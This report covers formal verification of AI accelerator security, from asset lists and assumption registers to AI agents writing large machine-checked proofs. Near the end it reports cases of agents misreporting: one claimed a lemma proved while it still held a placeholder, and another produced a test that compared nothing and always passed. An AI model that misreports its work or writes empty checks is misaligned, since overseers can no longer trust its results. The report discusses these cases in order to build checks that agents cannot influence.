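An attacker may also be able to observe more inside an accelerator than on a separate security device, which has fewer connections shared with other circuits. Parfait's HSM communicates with the outside through one simple serial connection, and the proof covers every signal on it. In an accelerator, the root of trust may share a bus or a memory with circuits that run customers' programs. A customer might then notice that its own requests take longer while the root of trust is using a key. The proof would have to include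 these delays among the attacker's observations, and the old emulator might no longer be able to imitate them.

Anyone can rerun the Ibex proof or read Caliptra's source code, but only the accelerator's maker can check most of the interface assumptions, because they concern circuits that it keeps secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists two separate challenges. The first is to develop thoroughly vetted, open designs for secure boot and confidential computing, and the second is to get them into leading AI chips. The proofs about Ibex and Parfait's HSMs are progress on the first. The second requires accelerator makers to state and prove what their own circuits guarantee to the root of trust.

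## How would proofs fit into the development of a chip?

Most of the proofs described so far began with a finished design, but an accelerator's maker would have to keep its proofs valid while its engineers change the source code, buy blocks from other companies and update the firmware after the sale. Suppose a company is developing an accelerator that must meet the requirement "no tenant's data survives a change of owner". The accelerator has the scratchpad from the earlier example, which has 4,096 words and clears one per tick when the owner changes.

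| Stage | Who does the work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Assets and threat model | Security engineers | A list of every place that can hold a tenant's data, and of what attackers can see and do |
| Architecture | Chip architects and verification engineers | A plan for how the chip changes owners |
| Specification | Verification engineers and independent reviewers | Formal properties and a list of assumptions |
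| Source code | Designers | RTL with assertions beside it |
| Proof | Verification engineers | Invariants and proofs that run again after each change |
| Netlist | Implementation engineers | Gates, and a proof that they match the RTL |
| Sign-off | Project and security leads | A record of what the team has proved, assumed and left open |
| Firmware and updates | Firmware engineers | Proofs that the software meets the hardware's assumptions |

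### Finding everything that has to disappear

Security engineers start by listing the assets, which here means every place that can hold a tenant's data. The scratchpad is obvious, but it's easier to forget the caches, the queues of unfinished writes and the buffers in the copy engine, which moves data between the scratchpad and external memory. If the list omits one, the chip may still leak data even if every later stage succeeds. Hasan and colleagues report that engineers have traditionally done this work by hand, and that finding an asset late often means fixing the flaw after manufacture, at a far higher cost.

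The threat model could let tenant B run any program before and after tenant A's turn, and let the host request a change of owner at any moment. It could also include weaknesses from MITRE's list of important hardware weaknesses. Besides leftover data, the list includes debug ports with poor access control, debug modes that override locks, and protected memory ranges that overlap. Each raises a question about the scratchpad, such as whether someone can connect a debugger while it is being cleared.

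The architects' choices largely determine how hard the proof will be. If every block clears its own memory on its own schedule, the proof has to cover every order in which the blocks might finish. The proof is simpler if one controller stops A's programs, waits for unfinished work to complete, signals every block to clear its memory, and lets B in only when all of them have finished. The procedure should also take a fixed time, so that the delay reveals nothing about A. Clearing 4,096 words, one per tick, takes about four microseconds at a billion ticks per second.

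A faster design adds a marker bit to each word. A write sets the bit, a change of owner resets all 4,096 bits in one tick, and a read of an unmarked word returns 0. With 32-bit words, this makes the scratchpad only about 3 per cent larger. B sees what it would see after a real clearing, but A's data stay in the memory until overwritten, and a debugger could find them there. Whether this design meets the requirement depends on what "survives" means.

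### Writing the requirement down

SRI International (2025) calls specification "undoubtedly the Achilles' heel" of verification, because specifications are often ambiguous, inconsistent or wrong, and they keep changing. The sentence about tenants' data, for example, leaves open whether a crash of A's program counts as a change of owner, what should happen if the chip resets halfway through the clearing, and whether B may learn that A was active at all.

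Verification engineers have to settle these questions before they can write formulas. For this requirement they would probably want two kinds of property. One is noninterference between A and B. The other is a local rule for the designers of the scratchpad, which they can write as an assertion in SystemVerilog:

```
assert property (@(posedge clk) new_owner |-> mem[j] == 0);
```

Under the local rule, word *j* must be 0 at every clock tick when a new owner is taking over. As in the earlier proof, *j* stands for any address. This rule is easier to prove than the noninterference property, and if it fails, a designer can understand at once why. But the noninterference property can expose leaks through places that nobody put on the list.

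Kunz and colleagues warn that a property must describe what a circuit should do, not how the designer implemented it, since otherwise the designer's mistake ends up in the specification too. Suppose the scratchpad has a "done" signal that comes one word too early. The property "B takes over only after the done signal" would pass because it relies on the faulty signal, but the assertion above would fail for *j* = 4,095.

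Reviewers can test the specification with planted faults, as El-Hadedy did for WADJET. Some methods also check that the properties fully determine the design's behaviour, so that any two designs that satisfy them are equivalent. According to Kunz and colleagues, such a set of properties can expose undocumented functions in the RTL, including malicious ones that activate only under special circumstances.

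### Keeping the proofs up to date

Designers can write many of the assertions themselves, alongside the source code. Before anyone starts a proof, an automatic check called linting looks for suspicious coding and for signals that pass unsafely between circuits with different clocks. Linting can cover an entire chip in one run and needs no specification, but without one it can't check whether the scratchpad clears its memory.

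Kunz and colleagues (2023) cite an industry survey in which more than 40 per cent of chip projects used formal methods. Often this means designers scatter assertions through their code, and it is unclear how much of the design's behaviour the assertions cover. Companies then leave most of the verification to simulation.

The important security proofs should run again after every change, as lowRISC's do for Ibex. Suppose that six months into the project, a designer speeds up the scratchpad by adding a small buffer that holds the last eight words a program has read. The local assertion still passes, because all 4,096 words in the main memory are 0 when B takes over. But the two-copy proof fails, and the counterexample shows B reading A's 201 from the new buffer. The designer can fix this by clearing the buffer's eight words too. Kunz and colleagues point out that without such precise information,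 engineers often apply blanket fixes to weaknesses they don't fully understand, which can make the chip slower than necessary.

A passing result from the tool still needs some scrutiny. If two engineers have added assumptions that contradict each other, no run of the chip satisfies both, so the solver finds no counterexample and every property passes. The team can catch this mistake by asking the tool for an example of a complete change of owner, which it can't produce if the assumptions conflict. A proof that used to finish may also run out of time after a design change, and the team then has to treat the property as unproven.

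### From the source code to the factory

After tools turn the RTL into a netlist, an equivalence checker shows that the two behave identically. It pairs each stored bit in the RTL with its counterpart in the netlist, then proves by induction that the pairs always match and that the outputs agree. The checker can check the logic for each bit separately, so it works on much larger circuits than a security proof does.

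A theorem about the RTL applies to the gates only because equivalence checking connects the two. Kunz and colleagues note that the models above the RTL, which companies use to explore a design early, usually lack such a connection. A proof about one of those models may not hold for the chip.

Before manufacture, tools typically connect the chip's registers into long chains so that the factory can shift test values in and out. The chip behaves differently in this test mode, so engineers assume the mode is off when they compare the netlist with the RTL. But anyone who could turn it on during A's turn might shift A's data out of the registers. Somebody therefore has to prove that, once the chip has left the factory, test mode can't start until the chip has erased every tenant's data.

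Sign-off is the decision that a design is ready for the factory. For this requirement, sensible criteria would be:

- Every property has a complete proof. If the team has only a bounded search, a named person has accepted the gap.
- Every assumption has an owner and evidence that it is true.
- The properties catch all the planted faults that break the requirement.
- The netlist is equivalent to the exact version of the RTL in the proofs.

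The match between the RTL and the netlist is easy to break under time pressure. In the final weeks, engineers sometimes repair the netlist by hand because generating a new one would take too long. They then have to make the same change in the RTL and rerun the proofs, since the earlier proofs only cover the design as it was before the repair.

### Firmware and updates

Suppose the company also plans a cheaper accelerator with half the scratchpad. To use one design for both, the architects add a setting, LAST, which holds the highest address to clear. The hardware proof now fails, because the solver finds a case in which LAST is 100 and B reads word 101, which was not cleared. The verification engineers add the assumption that LAST is 4,095, and the proof succeeds again.

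The firmware sets LAST, so the firmware engineers have to prove that it is 4,095 whenever the owner changes. Kunz and colleagues describe how restrictions on the software become assumptions in the hardware proof, and how counterexamples from the hardware show the software engineers what they have to prove. A real chip can have a huge number of possible firmware settings, and some flaws in access control appear only with particular settings.

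Two years after the sale, the company releases a firmware update that makes changing owners faster. Programs declare how much of the scratchpad they will use, and the new firmware sets LAST to the end of that range. If A declares 1,000 words but writes to word 2,000, B can read what A wrote there. The circuit hasn't changed and the hardware theorem is still true, but it no longer applies because its assumption about LAST no longer holds.

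The company therefore needs to rerun the firmware proofs before it signs an update. Customers can use attestation to check that the firmware's hash is on a list of proven versions. The chip should also reject older versions, since an attacker could otherwise reinstall one with a known flaw. Storing LAST in fuses at the factory would be more robust because it removes the assumption about the firmware, though someone would still have to check that the factory sets the fuses correctly.

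### An assumption that nobody proved

The general method for joining such proofs is assume-guarantee reasoning. The notation ⟨*A*⟩ *M* ⟨*G*⟩ means that module *M* guarantees *G* as long as its surroundings satisfy *A*. The simplest rule is:

if ⟨true⟩ *M*₁ ⟨*A*⟩ and ⟨*A*⟩ *M*₂ ⟨*G*⟩, then *M*₁ and *M*₂ together guarantee *G*

Here "true" means that *M*₁ needs no assumptions. Engineers say that *M*₁ discharges the assumption of *M*₂. The rule works only if *A* is the same statement in both places, not just a similar-sounding one.

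In the example, the proof about the scratchpad assumes that no write arrives during the clearing. The scheduler's engineers have proved that the scheduler starts no new instructions during a change of owner. At a meeting, everyone agrees that this proof justifies the assumption, overlooking that a write can spend several ticks in the queue between the scheduler and the scratchpad and so could still arrive during the clearing.

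| Tick | What happens | Word 3 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A's last instruction puts "write 201 to word 3" in the queue | A's old value |
| 1 | The change of owner begins, and the scratchpad clears word 0 | A's old value |
| 4 | The scratchpad clears word 3 | 0 |
| 6 | The write leaves the queue | 201 |
| 4,096 | The scratchpad clears the last word | 201 |
| 4,097 | B becomes the owner | 201, and B can read it |

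Both proofs are correct, but neither covers the queue. To close the gap, the controller has to wait until the queue is empty before it starts clearing. The engineers also need to prove a third theorem, that an empty queue sends no writes as long as no new instructions arrive. The scheduler's guarantee then satisfies the queue's assumption, and the queue's guarantee satisfies the scratchpad's.

As a safeguard, engineers can, with little extra work, turn every assumption into an assertion when they simulate the whole chip. The simulator would then report an error as soon as a write reached the scratchpad during the clearing. This works only if some test happens to leave a write in the queue at the right moment, so it can't replace the missing theorem, but the engineers might have learned from it that they needed one.

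NVDLA's configuration module relies on an assumption of this kind, namely that other circuits will block unauthorised requests. This is a legitimate way to divide the work, and one remedy Hasan and colleagues suggest is to enforce access control in front of the module. But whoever builds NVDLA into a larger chip has to know about the assumption and prove that it holds there.

A project therefore needs a register of its assumptions, which might contain these entries:

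| Assumption | Whose proof needs it | Who has to discharge it |
|---|---|---|
| No write arrives during the clearing | The scratchpad's | The designers of the queue and the controller |
| LAST is 4,095 | The controller's | The firmware engineers, after every update |
| Test mode is off | The equivalence check | The designers of the boot and debug circuits |
| Only authorised software can send configuration requests | The configuration module's | The designers of the bus |

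Kunz and colleagues expect that joining separate proofs will generally be more practical than modeling the hardware and software together. Joining them is still hard, because the software proof may be in a theorem prover and the hardware proof in a model checker, and some blocks may only have been simulated. At the time of their study, combining such results into a guarantee for a whole chip was still mostly unexplored for hardware.

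### Blocks from other suppliers

Suppose the company buys its copy engine from a supplier. The engine has an internal buffer that may still hold A's data when the owner changes, and the company may not know the buffer exists.

The industry body Accellera has a standard for passing on such information, Security Annotation for Electronic Design Integration (SA-EDI). Its working group had members from AMD, Intel, NVIDIA and other companies. As Aftabjahani, in *An Overview of Security Annotation for Electronic Design Integration (SA-EDI) Standard*, explains, the supplier delivers four kinds of data with the block:

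| Data | For the copy engine |
|---|---|
| Database | The catalogue of known weaknesses that the supplier used |
| Asset definition | The buffer, by its name in the RTL |
| Elements | The inputs, outputs and settings that can influence or reveal the buffer's contents |
| Security objectives | "The buffer's contents stay confidential", with the points of attack and the conditions that might violate this |

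A tool generates the elements from the RTL, and the supplier writes the rest by hand. The buyer generates the elements again and compares them with the supplier's. If they differ, the annotations don't match the code, and the buyer should stop. If they agree, the buyer decides which objectives matter for its own chip, adds any that are missing and verifies them.

Aftabjahani's example is a watchdog, a timer that resets a chip when its software hangs. The supplier warns that debug signals can change the timer's count, and gives the condition for this as a formula in which one input, the debug signal, equals 1. A model checker could use this formula directly. The buyer adds the objective that nothing may block the timer's reset signal.

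SA-EDI is a good starting point for a specification, but it doesn't require formal proof and allows the objectives to be verified by tests alone. It doesn't cover establishing trust in the supplier or detecting hardware Trojans. The comparison of elements can't reveal a forgotten asset either, because if the supplier leaves out the buffer, neither list will include it. *Asset Identification for Electronic Design IP*, from the engineering association IEEE, warns that a wrongly identified asset invalidates everything the supplier derives from it, and that SA-EDI gives little guidance on how to avoid this. Accellera (2023) handed SA-EDI to IEEE as the basis for a successor, P3164.

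If the supplier doesn't provide the source code, the buyer has to assume the block could be malicious. The proof then treats the copy engine as a box that can store everything it receives and send out anything at any time. It could give A's data to B, so the requirement fails. The supplier could solve this by proving that nothing the engine does after a reset depends on data it received before. The proof is needed because an ordinary reset often leaves the contents of memory blocks unchanged. Alternatively, the buyer could let the engine handle only encrypted data and change the key with every new owner. Even if the engine kept A's old data, B couldn't use it, provided that the encryption is sound and nobody can recover the old key.

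### What simulation and attack tests still have to do

Even a company with a complete set of proofs would go on testing, because each method answers different questions about the requirement.

| Question | Best method |
|---|---|
| Can any sequence of commands let B read A's data? | Proof |
| Does the real firmware change owners correctly under a realistic load? | Simulation of the whole chip |
| Does the finished chip still clear its memory if someone disturbs the voltage? | Tests on silicon |
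| Has everyone overlooked a way in? | Penetration testing |

Simulation and formal verification also require different knowledge. According to Kunz and colleagues, someone who writes simulations needs to understand the specification but not the inside of the design, so companies can easily outsource this work. Formal verification requires knowledge of the internal structure, and people with that expertise aren't always available. In industrial projects, though, formal methods have found a substantial number of bugs that earlier simulation had missed.

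Islam and colleagues add that methods for checking a design before manufacture generally can't handle combinations of attacks. Penetration testers can try such combinations, and the register of assumptions is a good place to start. If it lists "test mode is off", for example, they can try to turn test mode on. If an attack succeeds, the engineers have to find out whether the model, the specification or the threat model was wrong. They can then add a property that will catch the same flaw in later versions.

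### What certificates require

Some buyers will want an independent body to confirm all this. Common Criteria (2022) is the best-known international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. It has seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, and only the top two require formal models.

| Level | Description of the design | Attackers in the penetration tests |
|---|---|---|
| EAL5 | Semi-formal, in a restricted notation with a defined meaning | Moderate ability |
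| EAL6 | Semi-formal, plus a formal model of selected security policies | High ability |
| EAL7 | As for EAL6, plus formal specifications of the product's functions and its high-level design | High ability |

For the accelerator, EAL6 would require a mathematical statement of the policy that B learns nothing about A. EAL7 would extend the formal work to what the chip does and how its main parts work together. The detailed design can still be semi-formal at EAL7, and the developer links it to the source code with a complete mapping and thorough tests, so a machine-checked proof about the RTL isn't required. In this respect, the Ibex proof goes further than EAL7, the highest level, requires, but it lacks the independent tests and the checks on the development process.

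Common Criteria describes EAL7 as currently practical only for products with a narrow security function. That could fit a root of trust, but hardly a whole GPU. Common Criteria also describes EAL4 as probably the highest level that a company can economically reach with an existing product line. A company that wants a higher level has to plan for it from the beginning, when the architects can still choose a simple design.

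Certifying a product's parts doesn't give the whole product an equally strong certificate. Common Criteria has packages for products made of certified components, but they cover only attackers with fairly basic abilities, because evaluators get limited information about how each component works. An accelerator with an EAL7 root of trust could therefore get a much weaker certificate. According to atsec's *CC 2022 Transition* (2024), the scheme also has requirements for composite products, in which one component builds on another that is already certified. Evaluators check that the design respects the certified component's conditions and that the installed version is the one that was certified. These checks resemble discharging a proof's assumptions, but they don't have to be proofs.

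### RAND's secure data centre

The design of a chip's surroundings can also reduce how much needs proving. In August 2026, RAND published a plan for secure inference data centres, which would run finished models and protect them from the most capable state attackers. The plan divides the facility into strictly separate parts. Data diodes, which physically limit data to one direction, control the traffic, and the protocols for communication between the parts have formal proofs.

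A diode makes it easier to prove that secrets can't leak. On an ordinary two-way connection, engineers have to show that nothing secret can travel back with the replies. A diode has no return path, so they don't need to show this. But an inference service has to send out answers, so at least one outgoing path remains, and engineers still have to prove what can leave through it.

In RAND's "concept-to-circuit" method, designers start from the facility's purpose, include only the features it needs, and use formal methods for the most critical components. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) shows how such a process can begin. Comer, who works at RAND, and Young also aimed to protect an AI data centre from state attackers. They used a method from safety engineering that starts with the losses to prevent instead of a list of threats. They described the steps of the facility's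 work and a generic architecture, cut every step and feature they could do without, and defined what each controlling part must do and must never do. Then they refined the result and repeated the process.

| Topic | Decision |
|---|---|
| Availability | Users accept delays and interruptions |
| Software and connections | Fixed software, no networking |
| Design | Custom-made for one purpose |
| Materials | Few physical deliveries |
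| People | As few as possible on site |

Comer and Young conclude that adding security controls to general-purpose systems has limited potential. Their decisions would make the requirement about tenants' data much easier to meet. Users who accept delays won't mind slow, thorough clearing between owners. With fixed software, no update can change LAST. A facility built for a single purpose may rarely need to change owners.

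RAND says that such data centres can be built today with proven technologies. This claim is more plausible for the diodes and the separate parts than for the accelerators, because published proofs about commercial accelerators are lacking. The strict separation still reduces the damage that a flawed accelerator could do. RAND acknowledges that these restrictions limit general use, and recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A cloud company that regularly updates its accelerators and rents them to thousands of customers couldn't operate under these restrictions.

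### Germany's programme for whole systems

Cyberagentur's *Ecosystem Formally Verifiable IT* describes a more general attempt to develop methods for proving the security of hardware and software together. Cyberagentur, the German government's agency for cybersecurity research, says that nobody has yet done this successfully for a complex system. RAND's optimism is consistent with this, because RAND avoids much of that complexity. The agency expects the basic research to take five to ten years. Cyberagentur's *Secure systems* puts the funding at about 42 million euros over four years. The study by Kunz and colleagues was one of five preparatory studies.

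| Project | Goal |
|---|---|
| Formula-V | Verify a small operating system and a RISC-V processor with the same tools |
| PROTECT | Combine different methods, starting with a very simple system and moving to larger ones |
| Kry10 and Proofcraft's project | Provide assurance for systems with several cores that can change their software while running |
| Clash Formal | Describe hardware, software and the interface between them in one language, and build a verified smart card system |
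| PISTIs-V | Build an embedded system with proofs from the software down to critical parts of the hardware |

The agency suggests that the German government could help by requiring this kind of verification when it buys IT. None of the five projects is about AI accelerators, but several deal with problems that an accelerator's maker would face. PISTIs-V comes closest to the requirement about tenants' data. It plans to verify an instruction called fence.t in a RISC-V processor. The instruction removes the traces that one program leaves in the processor's shared circuits before another program runs. Without it, the second program could learn about the first from small differences in timing, even if every word of memory were 0.

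## How much does a proof cost, and can AI write it?

Until recently, large proofs about computer systems took experts years. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives figures for two examples. The proof that seL4, the core of a small operating system, meets its specification took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. seL4 had about 8,700 lines of C, so the proof was about 23 times as long as the code. The proof for CompCert, a compiler that translates C programs into machine code, took about three person-years and 42,000 lines.

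At that pace, one person would verify about 435 lines of code a year, and the 13,000 lines of the Ibex processor core would take 30 years. This overstates the effort for hardware, because model checkers automate much of the proof that the seL4 team had to write out. But Ploix and colleagues still had to find almost all of Ibex's invariants by hand, and few companies will pay for such work on a product that keeps changing.

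In 2026, AI agents took over most of the proof writing. The biggest projects concern software, so applying their results to chips takes care.

### Signal's encryption, down to the machine code

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a proof about libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, report that AI agents wrote it in Lean, using a system called AlphaProof Code. The proof is about the compiled program, so a mistake in the compiler can't invalidate it. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes the main steps:

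1. Agents defined in Lean what each Arm instruction does to the processor's registers and memory, and how a Linux process behaves.
2. People and agents wrote formal specifications of what the encryption must achieve.
3. Agents wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean for the mathematical argument about the protocol.
4. They wrote another 5.3 million lines to connect that argument to the individual machine instructions.

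The job took four weeks. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), human experts reviewed every specification. Agents also audited the finished proof and flagged about 1 per cent of the code for a person to read. Kohli and Chaudhuri's summary puts the total length at more than three million lines, while Libnanews' *Signal* puts it at about 6.5 million, the sum of the two parts above. If the 1 per cent refers to all the Lean code, that is still about 65,000 lines on the higher count.

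The theorems cover how two people agree on a secret key and how their keys change as they exchange messages. Someone who briefly gets hold of a key should not be able to read older messages, or new ones once the keys have changed.

To test the method, the researchers restored two bugs that Signal had fixed in a copy of the code. In both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. This is better evidence of a flaw than a failed attempt to prove the code secure, which might only mean that the agents stopped before finding a proof.

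The result assumes that the basic cryptographic functions are secure, without checking their code. Clubic's *Et si l'IA pouvait prouver qu'un logiciel est sécurisé* reports that the result covers conversations between two people but not group chats, and that the researchers were able to build on earlier formal work on Signal. A team starting without such work would probably need longer.

### Turning tests into theorems

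A few weeks earlier, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem had proved a much simpler property of many more programs. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

Many libraries come with a fuzz harness, a short program that feeds random bytes to the library while another program watches for crashes. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes how Anthropic and Theorem's system turns each harness into the theorem that the compiled program never crashes, whatever bytes it receives. An agent then writes a proof, and Rocq's kernel checks it. The system did this for 239 entry points, the places where a program can call a library. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), or about 750,000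 lines per entry point.

The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report, describes one in an image decoder that appears only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. A fuzzer could run for years without trying such an input, but a proof has to cover it. Claude repaired bugs and then proved the repaired versions correct.

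"Never crashes" is a convenient property because nobody has to write a specification for each library. But it is also a weak one, since an image decoder that turned every picture black would satisfy it.

*Pre-QED* also points out that a harness usually makes one fixed sequence of calls, so the theorem covers only that sequence. If a harness decodes a single image and stops, the proof doesn't cover a program that decodes two in a row. The second call might reveal data left over from the first, much as GPUs leaked data through their scratchpads. The paper proposes that an agent first read the library's code and documentation and extract the rules for using it, such as which calls must come first. The theorem would then cover every program that follows these rules.

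Chip companies could reuse their tests in the same way. A simulation of the toy chip might have tenant A write 201, switch owners, and let tenant B read. Replacing 201 with an arbitrary value turns this test into a theorem about all 256 values. But the theorem would still miss a leak that needs two switches, unless it also covers any sequence of commands.

### Weeks instead of years, at an unknown price

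Smaller projects show which parts of the work take the most time. *SafeJIT* (2026) describes an engine that translates programs into machine code while they run. AI agents helped verify it in 29 calendar days. Each function's proof relies only on the specifications of the functions it calls, so once those specifications were written, different agents could prove different functions at the same time. The remaining functions took three days.

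The SafeJIT proof is about 75 times as long as the code. Writing a proof that long would be prohibitive for a human team, but much of it is easy and repetitive, with one small theorem for each form of machine instruction. The paper concludes that for AI agents, a proof's difficulty matters much more than its length.

Microsoft's work on SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library, has a lower ratio. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) report 237,000 lines of Lean for 16,700 lines of code, or about 14 to one. AI agents write the proofs, while experts design and review the formal versions of the cryptographic standards. Slides from Lean (2026) quote Ho as saying, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." According to Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*, preview versions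 of Windows already use some of the verified code.

Agents also ported CompCert's entire proof from Rocq to Lean in six weeks, according to *CompCert4Lean* (2026). They had a finished proof to work from, so this doesn't show how long they would need to verify a new compiler. A better comparison with seL4 is xv6, a small operating system kernel of about 6,700 lines. *SafeJIT* reports that verifying xv6 with agents took 102 calendar days, including the time to develop the method.

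| Project | Who wrote most of the proof | Time |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 | People | About 20 person-years |
| CompCert | People | About 3 person-years |
| CompCert in Lean | AI agents, from the existing proof | 6 weeks |
| xv6 | AI agents | 102 calendar days |
| SafeJIT | AI agents | 29 calendar days |
| Signal's library | AI agents | 4 weeks |

The table gives some figures in person-years, which measure labour, and others in calendar days, which measure only elapsed time. Four weeks with a thousand agents may cost far more than four weeks with ten, and the experts who wrote and reviewed the specifications also had to be paid. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* notes that DeepMind has not disclosed what the project cost. Large proofs have clearly become much faster to produce, but it's harder to say how much cheaper they are.

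These projects also all succeeded, and teams are less likely to publish failed attempts, so the published results may be too optimistic. Galois' *High Voltage* describes a test that avoids this problem by naming its target in advance. With funding from RAND, Galois and another company, Math, Inc., will try to verify about 1,200 lines of WireGuard, the part of the Linux kernel's code that sets up encrypted network connections. The code is already in use and wasn't written to be easy to verify.

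### What carries over to chips

The firmware of a security processor is the closest match to these projects. The 239 library proofs are about RISC-V machine code, and both Ibex and the processor in Caliptra run RISC-V. But the libraries run as single-threaded programs in a mathematical model of Linux. Firmware has to read fuses, start encryption circuits and respond to interrupts, and other parts of the chip may write to its memory while it runs. Someone would have to model all of this in place of Linux.

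The proof would also have to be about secure boot rather than the absence of crashes. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that an AI code review found a flaw in Caliptra's update process that could let the root of trust run unverified firmware. A program can have this flaw and never crash, so a proof that it never crashes wouldn't rule out the flaw.

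DeepMind's theorems also assume that Arm processors carry out their instructions as defined. The Ibex proof justifies the equivalent assumption for one RISC-V core, but the definition itself can be wrong. The work on xv6 uncovered a bug in the Sail definition of RISC-V, the kind of document the Ibex proof uses as its specification.

Proofs about the RTL are harder. In a program like SafeJIT, one function calls another and waits for the result, so an agent can usually consider one function at a time, whereas thousands of registers in a circuit can change at every clock tick. Dividing the design into modules helps, since each module can have its own specification and its own agent, but the agents' proofs have to fit together as exactly as those of human engineers.

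Proof length is unlikely to be the obstacle for small designs. At SafeJIT's ratio of proof to code, a proof about Ibex would have about a million lines, less than a sixth of the length of the Signal proof. This estimate is rough because a line of RTL may need more or less proof than a line of C. An accelerator's shared caches, memory controllers and schedulers would be harder to verify.

Agents could make the most difference after the first proof is finished. Adding a small buffer made the scratchpad's two-copy proof fail. After a change like that, an agent could read the counterexample, suggest clearing the buffer, find the new invariant and run the proof again the same day. The slides from Lean describe this happening with SymCrypt, whose proofs adapt as engineers rewrite the code for new hardware. If the same works for RTL, a company could make its design faster and still have a valid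 proof.

Only someone with the source code can use agents in this way. Anyone with enough computing power can do so for open designs such as Caliptra, but only the maker can for a commercial GPU.

### Invariants and assertions written by AI

An AI that helps with a hardware proof can write invariants, which are part of the proof, and assertions, which often belong to the specification.

The solver rejects a bad invariant, as in Fan and colleagues' model checker, so the mistake only wastes time. A bad assertion is more dangerous because the solver can check whether the chip satisfies it but not whether it expresses what the engineers wanted.

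Researchers have built many tools that write assertions. Hasan and colleagues survey them, along with tools for other stages of verification:

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| AutoSVA | Generates properties from the RTL and improves them with feedback from the verification tool |
| LISA and STELLAR | Look up relevant material and guide the language model with it |
| AssertionLLM | Uses a language model trained specially for assertions, after finding limits in ordinary ones |
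| DIVAS | Looks for known types of weakness in a chip's specification and writes assertions against them |
| LLM-IFT | Reasons about where information can flow |

The survey gives no success rates for these tools, but it lists three conditions for a useful assertion: it must compile, run correctly and meaningfully restrict the design. A tool can easily check the first condition automatically and can report most failures of the second. The third is the one that matters for security, and a high score on the first two is weak evidence that an assertion meets it.

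Language models can also suggest repairs. Hasan and colleagues mention an experiment in which the models produced better candidate fixes for a set of hardware security bugs than earlier automatic methods did. A good specification is very useful here because engineers can rerun the proof on the repaired design.

An experiment with software shows how much depends on knowing the right property. Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos 5 the source code of older versions of four libraries, with 21 known bugs that each break a rule the code should follow. According to Help Net Security, the researchers first let the model work out the rules itself, then repeated the test with the rules supplied.

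| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Informal proofs of correctness | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Code review by an agent | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |

An informal proof is an argument in ordinary language that no computer checks. Even so, the model found every bug once it was given the statement to prove. The figures may be slightly inflated because recent models had memorized most of the bugs that were public by 2024. Finding a bug is also easier when someone has just pointed out which rule the code breaks. In a real project, nobody knows in advance which rule that is, so the engineers would have to supply all of them.

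Models are also getting better at finding the rules on their own. When reviewing code without hints, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. A similar improvement on hardware designs would help most with the assets and properties that people forget.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

We can trust millions of lines of proof that no human has read because the kernel rejects the proof if an agent skips a step or uses a false lemma. A false report from an agent, whether a lie or a mistake, doesn't affect the result. One of SafeJIT's agents reported a lemma as proved when it still contained "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean tracks these placeholders, so they are easy to find.

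Kernels can have bugs, and Lean has had some. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages, and that two versions are unlikely to share a bug. This is how the organisation behind Lean could confirm a roughly 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Hardware tools often rely on solvers that are much larger than a kernel. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes how AI agents built verified checkers for several kinds of solver. A solver that finds no counterexample must also produce a certificate, a record of its reasoning, and the checker confirms each step. People then don't have to trust the solver or the agents that wrote the checker's code, but they still have to trust the specification. The paper says no tool can check whether a specification is adequate.

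The simplest kind of bad specification is a vacuous one, which passes because the situation it describes never occurs. Suppose an agent has to write the rule that the scratchpad is empty when a new owner takes over. It might write:

```
assert property (@(posedge clk) (new_owner && !P) |-> mem[j] == 0);
```

P is the bit that is 1 while the chip clears its memory. The agent reasons that clearing should be over when the new owner takes over, so it adds the condition that P is 0. But on this chip, P is still 1 at the tick when ownership changes and becomes 0 only afterwards. The left side of the rule is therefore never true, so the rule never requires anything, and the solver proves it at once. The rule would also pass on a chip that handles P in the same way but never clears any memory.

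A tool can catch this mistake by searching for a run in which the left side is true. If there is none, the assertion is vacuous. A weak assertion is harder to catch:

```
assert property (@(posedge clk) new_owner |-> mem[0] == 0);
```

This assertion applies at every change of owner, so it isn't vacuous, but it checks only one word out of 4,096. An engineer can expose this weakness by planting a fault, such as stopping the chip from clearing word 7, and seeing that the assertion still passes. But engineers can plant only the faults they think of, so they would miss a buffer that everyone has forgotten.

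Agents produce empty checks in practice. In the work on solver checkers, one test was supposed to compare two sets of files, but the file names were wrong, so it compared nothing and always passed. The agent in charge noticed this itself, while independent reviews and planted faults caught other problems. The paper concludes that, for agents, "only checks they cannot influence are evidence".

SafeJIT reports a similar problem. The agent that wrote the proofs also wrote the model of how a running program interacts with its surroundings, and that model had two bugs. The proofs passed anyway because they were checked only against the model. Running the models as programs and comparing their behavior with the real code's exposes many such mistakes before anyone starts a proof. Engineers could do the same for a chip by running the specification and the RTL side by side in simulation.

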